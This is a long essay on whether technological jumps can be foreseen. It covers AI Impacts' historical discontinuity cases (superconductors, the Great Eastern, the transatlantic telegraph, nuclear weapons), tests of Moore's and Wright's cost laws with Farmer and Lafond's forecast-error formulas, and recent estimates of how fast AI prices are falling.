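Superconductors improved slowly for 75 years. In 1911 Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered superconductivity in mercury cooled to 4.2 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero), and over the following decades the highest temperature at which any known material superconducted rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year. The materials were mostly metals and alloys. In 1983 the physicists Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller turned to oxides containing copper, and in 1986 they found one that worked at about 35 kelvin, slightly above the supposed limit of 30 kelvin.

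The next year, Paul Chu's group and its collaborators found YBa2Cu3O7, which superconducts at 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts the discontinuity at 140 years, because the gain of 58 kelvin would have taken 141 years at the previous rate of 0.41 kelvin a year but took only one. The compound was also the first superconductor that liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin, could keep cold enough to work.

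A temperature chart gave very little warning of this. The 1986 material was 26 years ahead of trend, but earlier progress had been uneven enough that Grace did not count it as robust. Physicists had better evidence than the chart, because they knew that a ceramic was superconducting at a temperature that seemed impossible under their theory. This gave them reason to think the old trend no longer applied, but only about a year ahead, and they could not predict from it how far the next material would go.

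The evidence doesn't show that new science usually produces jumps. Grace noticed that the superconductor and nuclear weapons both followed major changes in basic science, but she was unsure whether this meant anything. One list she looked at had about 70 scientific advances of similar importance in the twentieth century, so a few were likely to turn up among the jumps by chance. AI Impacts found no jump from penicillin, which was on the same list. The eight trends closest to basic physics were not especially prone to jumps either. A discovery moves a record abruptly only if the new effect has a much higher limit than the old one and its first uses already come close to that limit.

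### Deciding to build something enormous

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refueling. The ship measured 22,990 tons by the old British measure of cargo capacity, while the largest Royal Navy ship of the line launched by then measured 3,759 tons. Assuming ship size was growing exponentially, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) puts the *Great Eastern* 416 years ahead of trend in capacity and 407 years ahead in weight.

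Part of this jump came from a real advance in ability. Wooden ships had reached their structural limits by the 1850s. The Navy's longest wooden warships, at 335 feet, strained so badly that their seams opened. The *Great Eastern* was more than twice as long, with a double hull of wrought iron and watertight compartments. Two years later, the iron-hulled HMS *Warrior* was 77 years ahead of the warship trend in capacity, so iron was letting other builders make larger ships too.

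But Brunel went much further than his customers needed. There was never enough traffic to Australia, so the owners put the ship on the Atlantic, where it could not compete with faster vessels. The company had expected its first American voyage to take in $700,000, but it took in $120,000. No American dry dock could hold the ship, which made repairs difficult after it struck a rock. The Great Ocean Liners' *The Evolution of Size* lists the *City of Paris*, a leading liner of 1889, at 10,499 gross tons, a little over half the size of the *Great Eastern*. Engineers could build very large ships by 1858, decades before companies could run them at a profit.

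Sempere gives the ship a much smaller lead of 41 years. He measured length instead of capacity, and he counted forward to 1899, when another ship exceeded it. Counting forward measures how long others took to catch up, rather than how surprising the record was, as the AI Impacts method does.

The choice of curve matters even more. The 416-year figure implies growth of only about 0.4% a year. Between 1804 and 1852 the Navy's records grew at about 0.8%, and extending that faster rate would cut the jump to roughly 210 years. The hyperbola that AI Impacts fitted to the warships has this form:

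tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

The constants c and d come from the data. On this curve, 1 ÷ tonnage³ falls in a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, when the predicted ship size becomes infinite. Each time the size of the largest ship doubles, the time remaining before that date shrinks to an eighth. In 1852, when the record was 3,759 tons, about 17 years remained. The curve predicts a ship of twice that size in 1867, with about two years remaining, but the Navy did not launch one until HMS *Inflexible*, of 8,946 tons, in 1876. The curve predicts a ship as large as the *Great Eastern* about four weeks before the end, so the *Great Eastern*, which appeared in 1858, was 11 years early. The same method applied to weight gives 13 years.

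The hyperbola predicts ships of any size by 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could be at most 11 years ahead of it, and even a much bigger ship would hardly have made the jump larger. The curve therefore makes the jump small partly by predicting something impossible. It also relies on hindsight, because the warship data run well past 1858. A shipbuilder in 1855 would have needed great confidence in the curve to expect a sixfold increase within 14 years, and anyone who kept trusting it would soon have been badly wrong. Still, growth had been accelerating, and a forecaster who assumed a constant percentage rate would have missed that. AI Impacts does not know why ship size followed this pattern. Grace wondered whether the same pressures had pushed Brunel up the curve until he reached some limit the warships had not yet met.

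The Paris Gun is even weaker evidence of an advance in ability. Germany used three of these guns to shell Paris from about 75 miles away in 1918. According to the space-history page *Paris Gun*, each shell weighed 120 kilograms but carried only 7 kilograms of explosive. The guns fired 351 shells and killed 256 people, but they could not hit anything smaller than a city, and their barrels wore out quickly. Grace suggests that a gun able to shoot 25 miles into the air may have been feasible for some time. Nobody had wanted one until Germany decided to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy and a tiny payload in return for range.

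The altitude record that the gun broke is also doubtful. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) warns that its data are especially likely to be incomplete, because many kinds of objects can go high for many reasons. It compared the gun mainly with crewed flights, a few other balloons and earlier artillery. But meteorologists had been sending up unmanned balloons with instruments for years. NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, has a photograph from July 1913 showing the launch of balloons that reached 23,870 meters. A press report of the time gave heights of 30,400 meters for a balloon from South Dakota in 1910 and 37,000 meters for a later one from Pavia, Italy.

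If the Pavia figure is right, the gun's 42,300 meters beat the record by only 14%. A straight line from the balloon record of 1803 to Pavia rises about 275 meters a year, which would put the gun roughly 12 years ahead of trend instead of 227. Measured against only the rapid progress of the last few years before the war, it might not be ahead at all. The Paris Gun probably should not count as a large, robust discontinuity. Removing it would leave nine events, which is within the margin of error that Grace had allowed for. The result also depends on the metric. When AI Impacts (2022) counted only altitudes reached by people, 1918 was no longer on the list, and the only jump of more than ten years was Gagarin's flight, at 23 years.

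Records for size and height depend on both what people can build and what they choose to pay for. If builders could already make something larger than anyone had paid for, one determined backer can set a record with little new invention. The Egyptian pyramids may be an example, though too little is known about earlier building to say how much of the jump came from new technique. Such jumps are hard to predict from any trend, but a huge construction project is usually visible long before it is finished. People who saw Brunel's hull on the riverbank knew that the ship would break the size record.

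### Making the first connection

In 1866 the *Great Eastern* was finally put to a use that suited it, laying the second working telegraph cable across the Atlantic. People had been using telegraphs on land for years, but a cable that stops halfway across the ocean is useless, so every message across the Atlantic had to go by ship until a complete cable worked.

At the record steamship speed, an Atlantic crossing took about nine days. The 1858 cable was poor even by the standards of its day. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) recounts that President Buchanan's 149-word reply to Queen Victoria took 10 hours to send, because operators had to confirm and repeat the weak signals. Even so, a 25-word note would have crossed in roughly two to four hours at the speeds of the two leaders' messages. The cable had carried only about 400 messages when an engineer raised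 the voltage to strengthen the signal and destroyed the insulation.

The 1866 cable produced a second jump, of 1,335 years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* tracks the best speed achieved so far, so it measures this jump against the 1858 cable, which had failed almost eight years earlier. Merchants had gone back to sending letters by ship, so for them the change in 1866 was more like a repeat of the 1858 switch from ships to cable.

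AI Impacts had expected jumps on this metric because it is narrow. A general record for message speed would have included the land telegraph and, before that, chains of signal towers, so it would have advanced in more steps. The jump disappears on a broader measure, information carried multiplied by distance, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020). That report has a note about uncorrected errors, though the group expects its conclusion to hold despite them.

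A first connection resembles a threshold crossing, with the length of cable that engineers can lay playing the role of an aircraft's range. It differs in how visible it is beforehand. The speed of a telegraph was already known from land, and the attempts to lay a cable in 1857, 1858 and 1865 were public, but nobody could predict which attempt would work. The 1865 cable snapped after more than a thousand miles had been laid. Cyrus Field, the American businessman behind all five attempts, spent years looking for money after the first cable failed. Grace thinks his persistence could have brought the telegraph forward by years, although it would have made little difference to the size of the jump. People had plenty of warning that a large jump was possible, but they could not have predicted its date to within several years.

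### Why a jump often opens a faster period

Grace noticed that jumps and sharp changes of rate overlapped in 14 trends out of 15. Some of this overlap would occur by chance, because more than half of the 38 trends had a discontinuity somewhere. But the two so often happened at the same moment that chance would not explain the timing, whereas a threshold crossing would.

Suppose an established technology stands at 100 and gains 1 unit a year, while a newcomer stands at 20 and gains 10. If both can compete from the start, the newcomer takes the lead after about nine years. The record does not jump, but its growth rises from 1 unit a year to 10. If instead some other limitation keeps the newcomer out until year 20, it enters at 220, when the old technology has reached only 120. The record then jumps by about a century of progress at the old rate and continues at the faster one. In this example,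 the newcomer's faster improvement contributes to both the jump and the change of rate, but the jump also requires the delay in its entry.

The Atlantic records follow this pattern. Liners had been gaining about 0.22 knots a year, but between 1919 and 1945 the record rose from 106 to 288 knots, or 7 knots a year, about thirty times as fast. A new principle can also speed up progress, because it makes a whole class of materials or designs available at once. After the discovery of YBa2Cu3O7, researchers tried related compounds, and the superconductor temperature record rose by 5.7 kelvin a year instead of 0.41, passing 130 kelvin in 1993. Progress can also speed up after an invention even when it is hard to establish that the invention caused a jump. AI Impacts estimates that the number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the printing press and every 43 years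 after it.

But the faster period may be short. Sabine's Newsletter reports that a team in Texas has achieved superconductivity at 151 kelvin at normal pressure, beating a record of 133 kelvin set in 1993. At the faster rate of 5.7 kelvin a year, that gain would have taken about three years instead of roughly three decades. Egyptian builders went from the 62.5 meters of the Pyramid of Djoser to 146.5 meters in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for almost 4,000 years.

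Some jumps do not lead to faster progress. Modern intercontinental missiles are probably not much faster than the first ones, because a missile needs only enough speed to reach its target. The *Great Eastern* left other shipbuilders with no reason to compete on size. After a jump, a forecaster should therefore ask whether it came from a technology that was already improving quickly and has room to continue. If it came from one person's ambition, the old trend is a better guide to what everyone else will build next.

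### Famous inventions that barely moved the trend

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* (2020) puts the largest departure from trend in American syphilis deaths at only five years of progress. That departure came around 1940, two years before the United States had enough American-made penicillin to treat ten patients. Reported cases fell by about 80% over fifteen years, but the biggest yearly change equaled four years of earlier progress. The Surgeon General began a national campaign against syphilis in 1938, which may explain part of the early decline.

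The older drugs were also more effective than their reputation suggests. A course of arsenic and bismuth cured more than 90% of the patients who finished it. But the course lasted about a year and could be seriously toxic, so perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to be cured. Penicillin took about eight days and had success rates of 80 to 85% in the trials that AI Impacts cites. Multiplying the older cure rate by the share of patients who completed treatment implies that the older drugs cured about 23% of everyone who started. If nearly all patients completed penicillin treatment, as one review suggested, penicillin cured around 80%. This comparison is rough because the studies may have defined a cure differently.

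On this view, penicillin made a cure three or four times as likely overall, while the cure rate among patients who finished treatment hardly changed. Even the overall gain may not have been a large discontinuity, because the arsenic drugs had been a huge improvement on mercury only about thirty years earlier. AI Impacts investigated only syphilis, and penicillin may have produced a jump in the treatment of other infections, such as sepsis.

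Whether Whitney's cotton gin caused a large jump depends more on which figures one believes. Bill of Rights Institute's *Eli Whitney and the Cotton Gin* gives the familiar account that American cotton exports grew from less than 150,000 pounds before the gin to more than 18 million by the turn of the century. AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney’s cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* found that production and exports were already rising about as steeply before the gin's invention in 1793. But the production series starts only in 1790, and the export figure for that year is oddly low, so the earlier trend is not well established.

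Whitney also had competition. Commonplace's *How Eli Whitney Single-Handedly Started the Civil War* points out that he did not invent the cotton gin. Planters already had roller gins worked by foot, animals or water, and a self-feeding model had appeared in 1788. AI Impacts calculated leads of more than a thousand years for two of these earlier machines, but suspects that gaps in the records are responsible. Whitney's machine was faster and could handle the short-fibered cotton that grew well inland, but it damaged the fibers. Many plantations bought the new gin within five years, while others kept their foot gins until the 1860s. The historian Angela Lakwete, who wrote a book on the cotton gin, describes its whole history as one of continuity.

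Both inventions replaced something already improving quickly, and both were better in ways the standard metric didn't measure. A doctor in 1943 who looked only at cure rates among patients who finished treatment would have seen little reason to switch to penicillin.

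## How well does extrapolating a trend predict what comes next?

Extrapolation works fairly well for the cost of a technology that is already improving, and researchers have measured its typical error. For a price as volatile as that of solar panels, a ten-year forecast based on twenty years of data should fall within a factor of about 2.2 of the actual price about two-thirds of the time. Most tests use cost per unit because it can be measured for very different products, such as a ton of aluminum, a transistor or a watt of solar capacity.

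### Two laws of falling cost

Gordon Moore's observation about chips has a general form that applies to any technology: cost falls by the same percentage every year. If r is the yearly rate of decline and t the number of years, then:

cost = starting cost × e^(−r × t)

Costs fall at very different rates across technologies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the average decline at about 39% a year for transistors and about 3% for Japanese beer.

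Wright's law replaces time with experience. Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, in a study of airplane costs, that cost falls by a fixed share each time cumulative production (the total number ever made) doubles:

cost = cost of the first unit × (cumulative production)^(−w)

If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. If the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80 and the four-thousandth $64.

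The choice between the laws matters to anyone who wants to speed up progress. Under Moore's law, costs fall over time whatever governments and companies do. Under Wright's law, a country that buys more solar panels gets cheaper ones sooner. The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by doing, but according to *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, production may only accompany the research and effort that lower costs.

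Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart by their forecasts. The economist Devendra Sahal showed why in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially, each doubling takes the same number of years, so a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling is also a fixed percentage fall per year. For example, if production doubles every three years and cost falls by about 10% a year, cost falls by about 26% per doubling, and both laws give the same forecast. The forecasts differ only if production's growth rate changes. If production began doubling every year and a half, Wright's law would predict a fall in cost of about 18% a year, while Moore's law would still predict about 10%.

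### Testing the laws on the past

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested both laws and four rivals on 62 technologies. Most were chemicals, computer hardware or energy technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data each. To measure how well each law predicts, rather than how well it fits past data, the researchers fitted it to the data available at some past date and compared its forecasts with what happened next. They repeated this for every possible starting date and horizon.

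Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law based only on yearly production, which attributes progress entirely to economies of scale, did worse at short horizons. A formula combining Moore's and Wright's laws fit past data well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the final comparison. With only a few decades of data, a more flexible formula can easily fit noise instead of a real pattern.

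Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, so knowing how erratic a particular technology has been helps a forecaster more than choosing the best law. Checking one law against the other doesn't help much either. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the two err in the same direction and by a similar amount in the vast majority of cases.

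Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, as Sahal's explanation requires. They therefore could not tell from their data which law would predict better after a sudden change in production. They suspected that Moore's law would predict less accurately over longer periods, because computing had improved faster than exponentially over many decades.

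### How large an error to expect

A forecast is much more useful if it comes with a probable error. Farmer and Lafond derived one by treating the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change. It is negative for an improving technology, and a drift of −0.10 means a fall of about 10% a year. The shock is a random amount that differs from year to year. Its standard deviation, K, measures how erratic the technology is.

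In a random walk, a price shock persists, so the forecast starts from the latest price and continues at the average past rate. With a line fitted to all the past data, an unusually expensive year is a temporary departure, and the next forecast returns to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk was more accurate on average, especially over short horizons.

If the shocks are independent of each other, the variance of the forecast error in the logarithm is:

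K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The symbol τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term, τ, comes from future shocks and would remain even if the forecaster knew the true drift exactly. The second, τ²/m, comes from estimating the drift from limited data. An error in the drift throws the forecast off by more each year, which is why τ is squared, and a longer record makes that error smaller.

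With K = 0.15, m = 20 and τ = 10, the bracket is 10 + 100/20 = 15. The variance is 0.0225 × 15, or about 0.34, so the standard error is 0.58. Since e^0.58 is about 1.8, the real cost should be within a factor of 1.8 of the forecast about two-thirds of the time. If a product costs $100 and has been getting about 10% cheaper each year, the central forecast for its cost in ten years is $37, with a likely range of $21 to $66.

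A short record makes this much worse. With only five past changes the bracket doubles to 30, and the factor rises to 2.3. At a horizon of twenty years it is 4.5, and four-fifths of the variance comes from not knowing the drift. (K also has to come from the data, which adds a further correction of (m − 1)/(m − 3) to the expected squared error. It is about 1.1 for twenty changes but 2 for five.)

### When one good year follows another

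Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies. They based each forecast on only five past changes so that even short records could supply many tests, which gave them 6,391 forecasts up to twenty years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own K so that they could compare errors across technologies as different as milk and memory chips.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicted, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size. The likely reason is that shocks are correlated, so a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Such shocks cancel out less over a decade than independent ones would, which makes the errors larger. Some of the correlation may come from averaging a fluctuating price over each year, which makes neighboring years look more alike.

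The correction adds part of last year's shock to this year's. A parameter θ sets how much carries over, and the variance becomes:

K² ÷ (1 + θ²) × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m) − 2θ]

Setting θ to zero gives back the simple formula. The value that best matched the errors was 0.63, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next. In the worked example, using 0.63 raises the standard error from 0.58 to 0.78 and the factor from 1.8 to 2.2. The $100 product now has a likely range of $17 to $80 after ten years.

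The value of 0.63 is less certain than the rest. Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the same errors they were explaining, and a weighted average of estimates from the individual technologies gave only 0.25. But 0.63 matched the errors at nearly every horizon from one year to twenty, as well as their overall distribution, while 0.25 did not. The assumption that shocks are independent was clearly wrong. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be a little slower than forecast, though the evidence for this is weak.

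People who want warning usually care less about the cost in a given year than about when it will be low enough to matter. Dividing the error in the logarithm of the cost by the yearly rate of decline gives the approximate error in years. If costs fall 10% a year, a standard error of 0.78 on a ten-year forecast means an error of nearly eight years either way. Such a forecast is good evidence that panels will become cheap, but gives only a vague idea of when.

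Fast-moving technologies have more erratic costs, but the dates when they reach a given cost are no harder to predict. In the data, K, which measures how erratic the costs are, averages about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline in the logarithm of cost. With the same twenty years of data and a ten-year horizon, a typical technology with a drift of −0.10 has a timing error of about five years. At a drift of −0.50, roughly the transistor's rate, the timing error is only about four years, although the cost forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of eight.

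### Solar power: the trend and the experts

In 2013 a watt of solar module capacity cost $0.82, about 1/2,330 of its 1956 price after adjusting for inflation. Farmer and Lafond used prices since 1980 to forecast that the decline of roughly 10% a year would probably continue. They gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

The models that inform climate policy were far more pessimistic. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* compares 2,905 projections by nine modeling teams of the cost of solar systems between 2010 and 2020 with what happened. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year, and every projection was below 6%. Costs actually fell 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost about $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate, and at least $54 in every projection, but it actually cost about $20. If the older trend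 of 10% a year had continued, it would have cost $35. That is also too high, but only by about one standard error, given how volatile solar module prices are.

Many of these models already contained Wright's law. Without limits, the law could make the models show an implausibly fast switch to solar, because cheaper panels lead to more production, which lowers their cost further. The modelers therefore limited how quickly solar could grow and set minimum costs for it. Actual costs repeatedly fell below those minimums. The modelers called their figures projections and did not intend them as forecasts, but governments still had to plan with them. The same models did better for mature technologies such as fossil fuels.

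Way and colleagues then tested their own version of Wright's law, with error estimates, by forecasting from past dates. For solar, wind and batteries, most later costs fell within the 95% range. However, they supplied the actual later production figures, so they were testing the link between production and cost. A real forecaster would also have to predict production, which Farmer and Lafond thought more likely than cost to depart from an exponential. Production eventually levels off as a market fills up, so its full path resembles an S. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, a doctoral thesis on energy forecasts, Wagenvoort (2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of fitting such curves.

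Experts have also been too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Extrapolating the trend would have helped there too, because the cost had generally been rising.

### The falling price of AI

The price of AI has fallen much faster than the prices in these tests, though estimates of the rate differ widely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, at first found that the price of a given level of performance was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They also noted that much of the improvement in benchmark scores had required more expensive models.

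The group's newer estimate, from *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), is that the price has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. The price here is the lowest cost at which any AI model could reach a set score on one of five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. For example, answering a doctoral-level science question with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents in January 2025 and 0.04 cents just under 18 months later. That drop is much faster than average because prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. They fall by a factor of about 75 a year at first and 4.7 a year two years later.

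*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) compares this decline with earlier ones. Its multiples make sense only as ratios of logarithmic rates, and the last column below converts them into yearly percentages. The periods come from *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

| Technology | Period | AI's price fell how many times as fast | Approximate fall per year |
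|---|---|---|---|
| AI at a fixed test score | 2021–2026 | – | 92% |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2022 | 4 | 47% |
| Computing power | 1940–2001 | 6 | 35% |
| Lithium batteries | 1991–2024 | 18 | 13% |
| Electricity | 1892–1973 | 54 | 5% |

At these rates, a hundredfold fall in price takes a little under two years for AI and more than thirty years for batteries. A steady fall in AI prices may therefore leave very little time between the first demonstration of a capability, when it is far too expensive to use widely, and its general use.

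The comparison favors AI somewhat because it sets five years of AI, of which only the last three have detailed data, against averages over decades. The cost of DNA sequencing also fell faster over a shorter period, by an average of 57% a year in the series that Farmer and Lafond used, which starts in 2001 and has 13 yearly observations. Against that rate, AI would be about three times as fast instead of four. A reader of the article also asked how much of the decline came from investors covering AI companies' losses.

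An index of the whole market shows a far slower decline in price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched posted prices with estimates of each model's ability. It found that, at constant quality, the price per token (the small unit of text by which companies charge) fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take about nine years. Individual models' own prices fell by only about 7% a year, because companies mostly leave old prices unchanged and offer more ability for similar money in the next model.

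Roodman tracks the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, including any savings from models that need fewer tokens, while Zhu's index covers expensive and cheap models alike. Zhu also looked at the price of a completed task and could not establish that it had fallen at constant quality. But those data cannot be used to test the factor of 13, because they include only 14 of the 87 models that set Epoch AI's price records. The price of the cheapest model with a given ability is more relevant to predicting when many people will be able to afford that ability, provided that the test scores reflect useful work.

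The decline in Zhu's index was also uneven. Half of it came in two months, when new models entered the market, and from January to July 2026 the index did not fall. A forecaster looking only at those seven months could have concluded that the trend was over.

The AI trend is still less reliable than the older ones. It has only three yearly changes (m = 3), so the correction (m − 1)/(m − 3) in Farmer and Lafond's formula divides by zero, and the formula gives no finite expected error. Quarterly data would avoid the division by zero but would still cover only three years.

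### What the tests leave out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant fall, including nuclear power and crude oil. That was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster looking at something new doesn't know whether its cost will fall. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* says that costs have stayed roughly constant for the "vast majority" of technologies. The original 66 had also all been sold for long enough to leave a price record, so failed inventions are mostly missing.

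Jumps as large as those AI Impacts found are also practically impossible under the random walk. With K = 0.15 and a decline of 10% a year, getting a century ahead of trend in one year would require a shock 67 times as large as K, which would divide the price by about 22,000. The chance of such a shock is effectively zero under a normal distribution, but the historical rate of large robust discontinuities was about 0.1% a year.

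Farmer and Lafond found little sign of extreme shocks in their forecast errors, but their data are a weak test for such rare events. The 53 series contain only about 1,000 yearly observations. If each technology had a 0.1% chance of a large jump each year, a sample of that size would contain one jump on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

Their selection rule could also have removed some jumps. They kept a technology only if its average yearly improvement was large compared with its year-to-year variation. If a cost stays flat for decades and then collapses in a single year, the collapse raises both the average and the variation, so the test statistic is exactly 1, too low to pass, however large the collapse is. Their error estimates therefore suit technologies that improve fairly steadily, and a forecast that uses them should include a separate allowance for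 a rare jump.

Extrapolation can still give warning that a new technology will cross a threshold if the technology already has a price record. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar power that cost a third as much in 2013 and was not getting cheaper. If the cost of solar falls by 10% a year, it needs about eleven years to catch up. Assuming the rival's cost never fluctuates, their formula gives solar a 10% chance of being cheaper after five years, 50% after eleven and 78% after twenty. Anyone with a stake in the rival would have good reason to start preparing well before the eleven years are up. But the solar price series behind this calculation begins in 1980, 22 years after solar cells were first put to practical use, on a satellite.

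## Did people at the time see past breakthroughs coming?

A few specialists usually saw breakthroughs coming, sometimes years ahead, while most other people found out afterwards. The specialists relied mainly on theory and experiments, because a technology that doesn't yet exist has no record to extrapolate. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because they brought one of the largest jumps AI Impacts measured and the physicists involved left a dated record of what they expected.

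### A jump that data on explosives could not predict

Explosives had improved very slowly. Early gunpowder had about half the power of TNT for its weight, and the best explosive of 1942 had 1.85 times the power of TNT. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, puts the best explosive of 1945 at 4,500 times the power of TNT and the best of 1960 at 5 million times.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* gets its figure of about 7,000 years by assuming exponential growth from gunpowder, around the year 800, to 1942, which is only about 0.11% a year. Other ways of drawing the trend give more than 3,000 years. The comparison slightly understates the jump because it counts the weight of the whole nuclear bomb but only the weight of the explosive in conventional ones.

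The jump was so large because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Splitting one kilogram of uranium releases about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki weighed more than four and a half metric tons but split only about a kilogram of plutonium, so there was still a lot of room for improvement after 1945. Physicists had known roughly how large the gap was since 1903, when Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy estimated that radioactive change released at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times. But nobody knew then how to release that energy on demand.

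Tracking costs would not have helped either. AI Impacts estimates that an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, or $111,000 with development included, while TNT cost around $10,500 a ton. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that the wartime bombs, including development, cost about as much per death as firebombing, and that by 1950 they were ten times cheaper. AI Impacts suggests in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* that forecasters can avoid surprises by finding measures that don't change abruptly. But a forecaster who had correctly predicted the cost of explosive energy would still not have known that a single plane could soon destroy a city.

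### How physicists came to expect a bomb

In September 1933 Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the methods of the time. Experimenters fired particles at atoms and nearly always missed the nucleus, so they used far more energy than they released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in London and looked for a way around the problem. Neutrons, discovered the year before, carry no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel them. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the number of reactions could double at every step. In uranium, about 80 doublings can split roughly a kilogram in around a millionth of a second. Szilard applied for patents on the chain reaction in 1934, and in 1936 he assigned one to the British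 Admiralty to keep it secret.

He did not know which element would work. After years of trying elements that failed, he wrote to the Admiralty on December 21, 1938, suggesting that it withdraw the patent. That same week, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon worked out that the uranium nucleus had split in two, and named the process fission. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had almost certainly split uranium in 1934, but thought it had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested at the time that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone followed this up.

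The warning then spread among physicists within weeks. Laboratories in several countries repeated the experiment, and by April 1939 groups in Paris and New York had shown that fission releases more than one neutron on average, as a chain reaction requires. Szilard asked his colleagues to keep this quiet, but the Paris group published. Within days, two German scientists wrote to their country's war ministry about the possibility of a new explosive.

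Experts still disagreed about whether a bomb was practical. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when asked what that meant, said ten percent. Niels Bohr thought a bomb would need uranium-235, a form that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and that separating enough of it would take the industrial effort of an entire country.

In March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need about 600 grams of pure uranium-235. Earlier estimates, for natural uranium, had run to many tons. A plane could carry 600 grams, and they told the British government that they knew of no effective defense. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, about eighty times their estimate, but their warning was still correct because a plane could carry that too.

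The first nuclear reactor followed in December 1942 at the University of Chicago. Physicists use k for the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. When k is below 1, a chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − k) fissions, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. When k reaches 1, the reaction sustains itself. Grace points out that when Yudkowsky compares AI to nuclear technology, he means this sudden change in a reactor, not the jump in explosive power. Fermi's team predicted the change by extrapolating a trend. As the team stacked layers of graphite and uranium, it plotted a quantity, based on the neutron count, that would fall to zero when k reached 1, so it could tell in advance which layer would start the reaction.

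Scientists were much less sure about the bomb. Before the test of July 16, 1945, they bet on the size of the explosion, and their guesses ranged from zero to 45,000 tons of TNT. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, chose 300 tons, and the result was about 21,000.

### Secrecy and the missing papers

American physicists began to hold back papers on fission in 1940. Newspapers had already reported that uranium-235 might be an enormous source of power, so an attentive reader had some early warning before the news stopped.

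In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through foreign journals for responses to a discovery he had made and found that the leading Western nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that their work had become secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Soviet spies had already reported on the British work, so his letter was only part of the warning Soviet leaders received.

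| Who | When they had serious notice | Time before Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists who followed the journals | Early 1939 | About 6½ years |
| President Roosevelt | October 1939, in a letter signed by Albert Einstein | Almost 6 years |
| British government | Spring 1940 | A little over 5 years |
| Soviet leaders | Late 1941 to spring 1942 | 3 to 4 years |
| Harry Truman | April 1945, on becoming president | Under 4 months |
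| Most of the public | August 6, 1945 | None |

Even experts in nuclear physics could fail to foresee the atomic bomb if they had no access to the American project. British intelligence was holding ten German nuclear scientists in a country house when the news of Hiroshima came, and hidden microphones recorded their reactions. Werner Heisenberg, a leader of the German uranium research, at first refused to believe that the weapon was an atomic bomb. Physicists advising the Japanese navy had concluded in 1943 that such a bomb was possible, but that even the United States probably could not build one during the war.

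### Powered flight

The Wright brothers doubted themselves two years before they succeeded. In the summer of 1901 their new glider produced only about a third of the lift they had expected, and on the way home Wilbur told Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. Wilbur recounted this in a 1908 speech and said he had distrusted his own predictions ever since.

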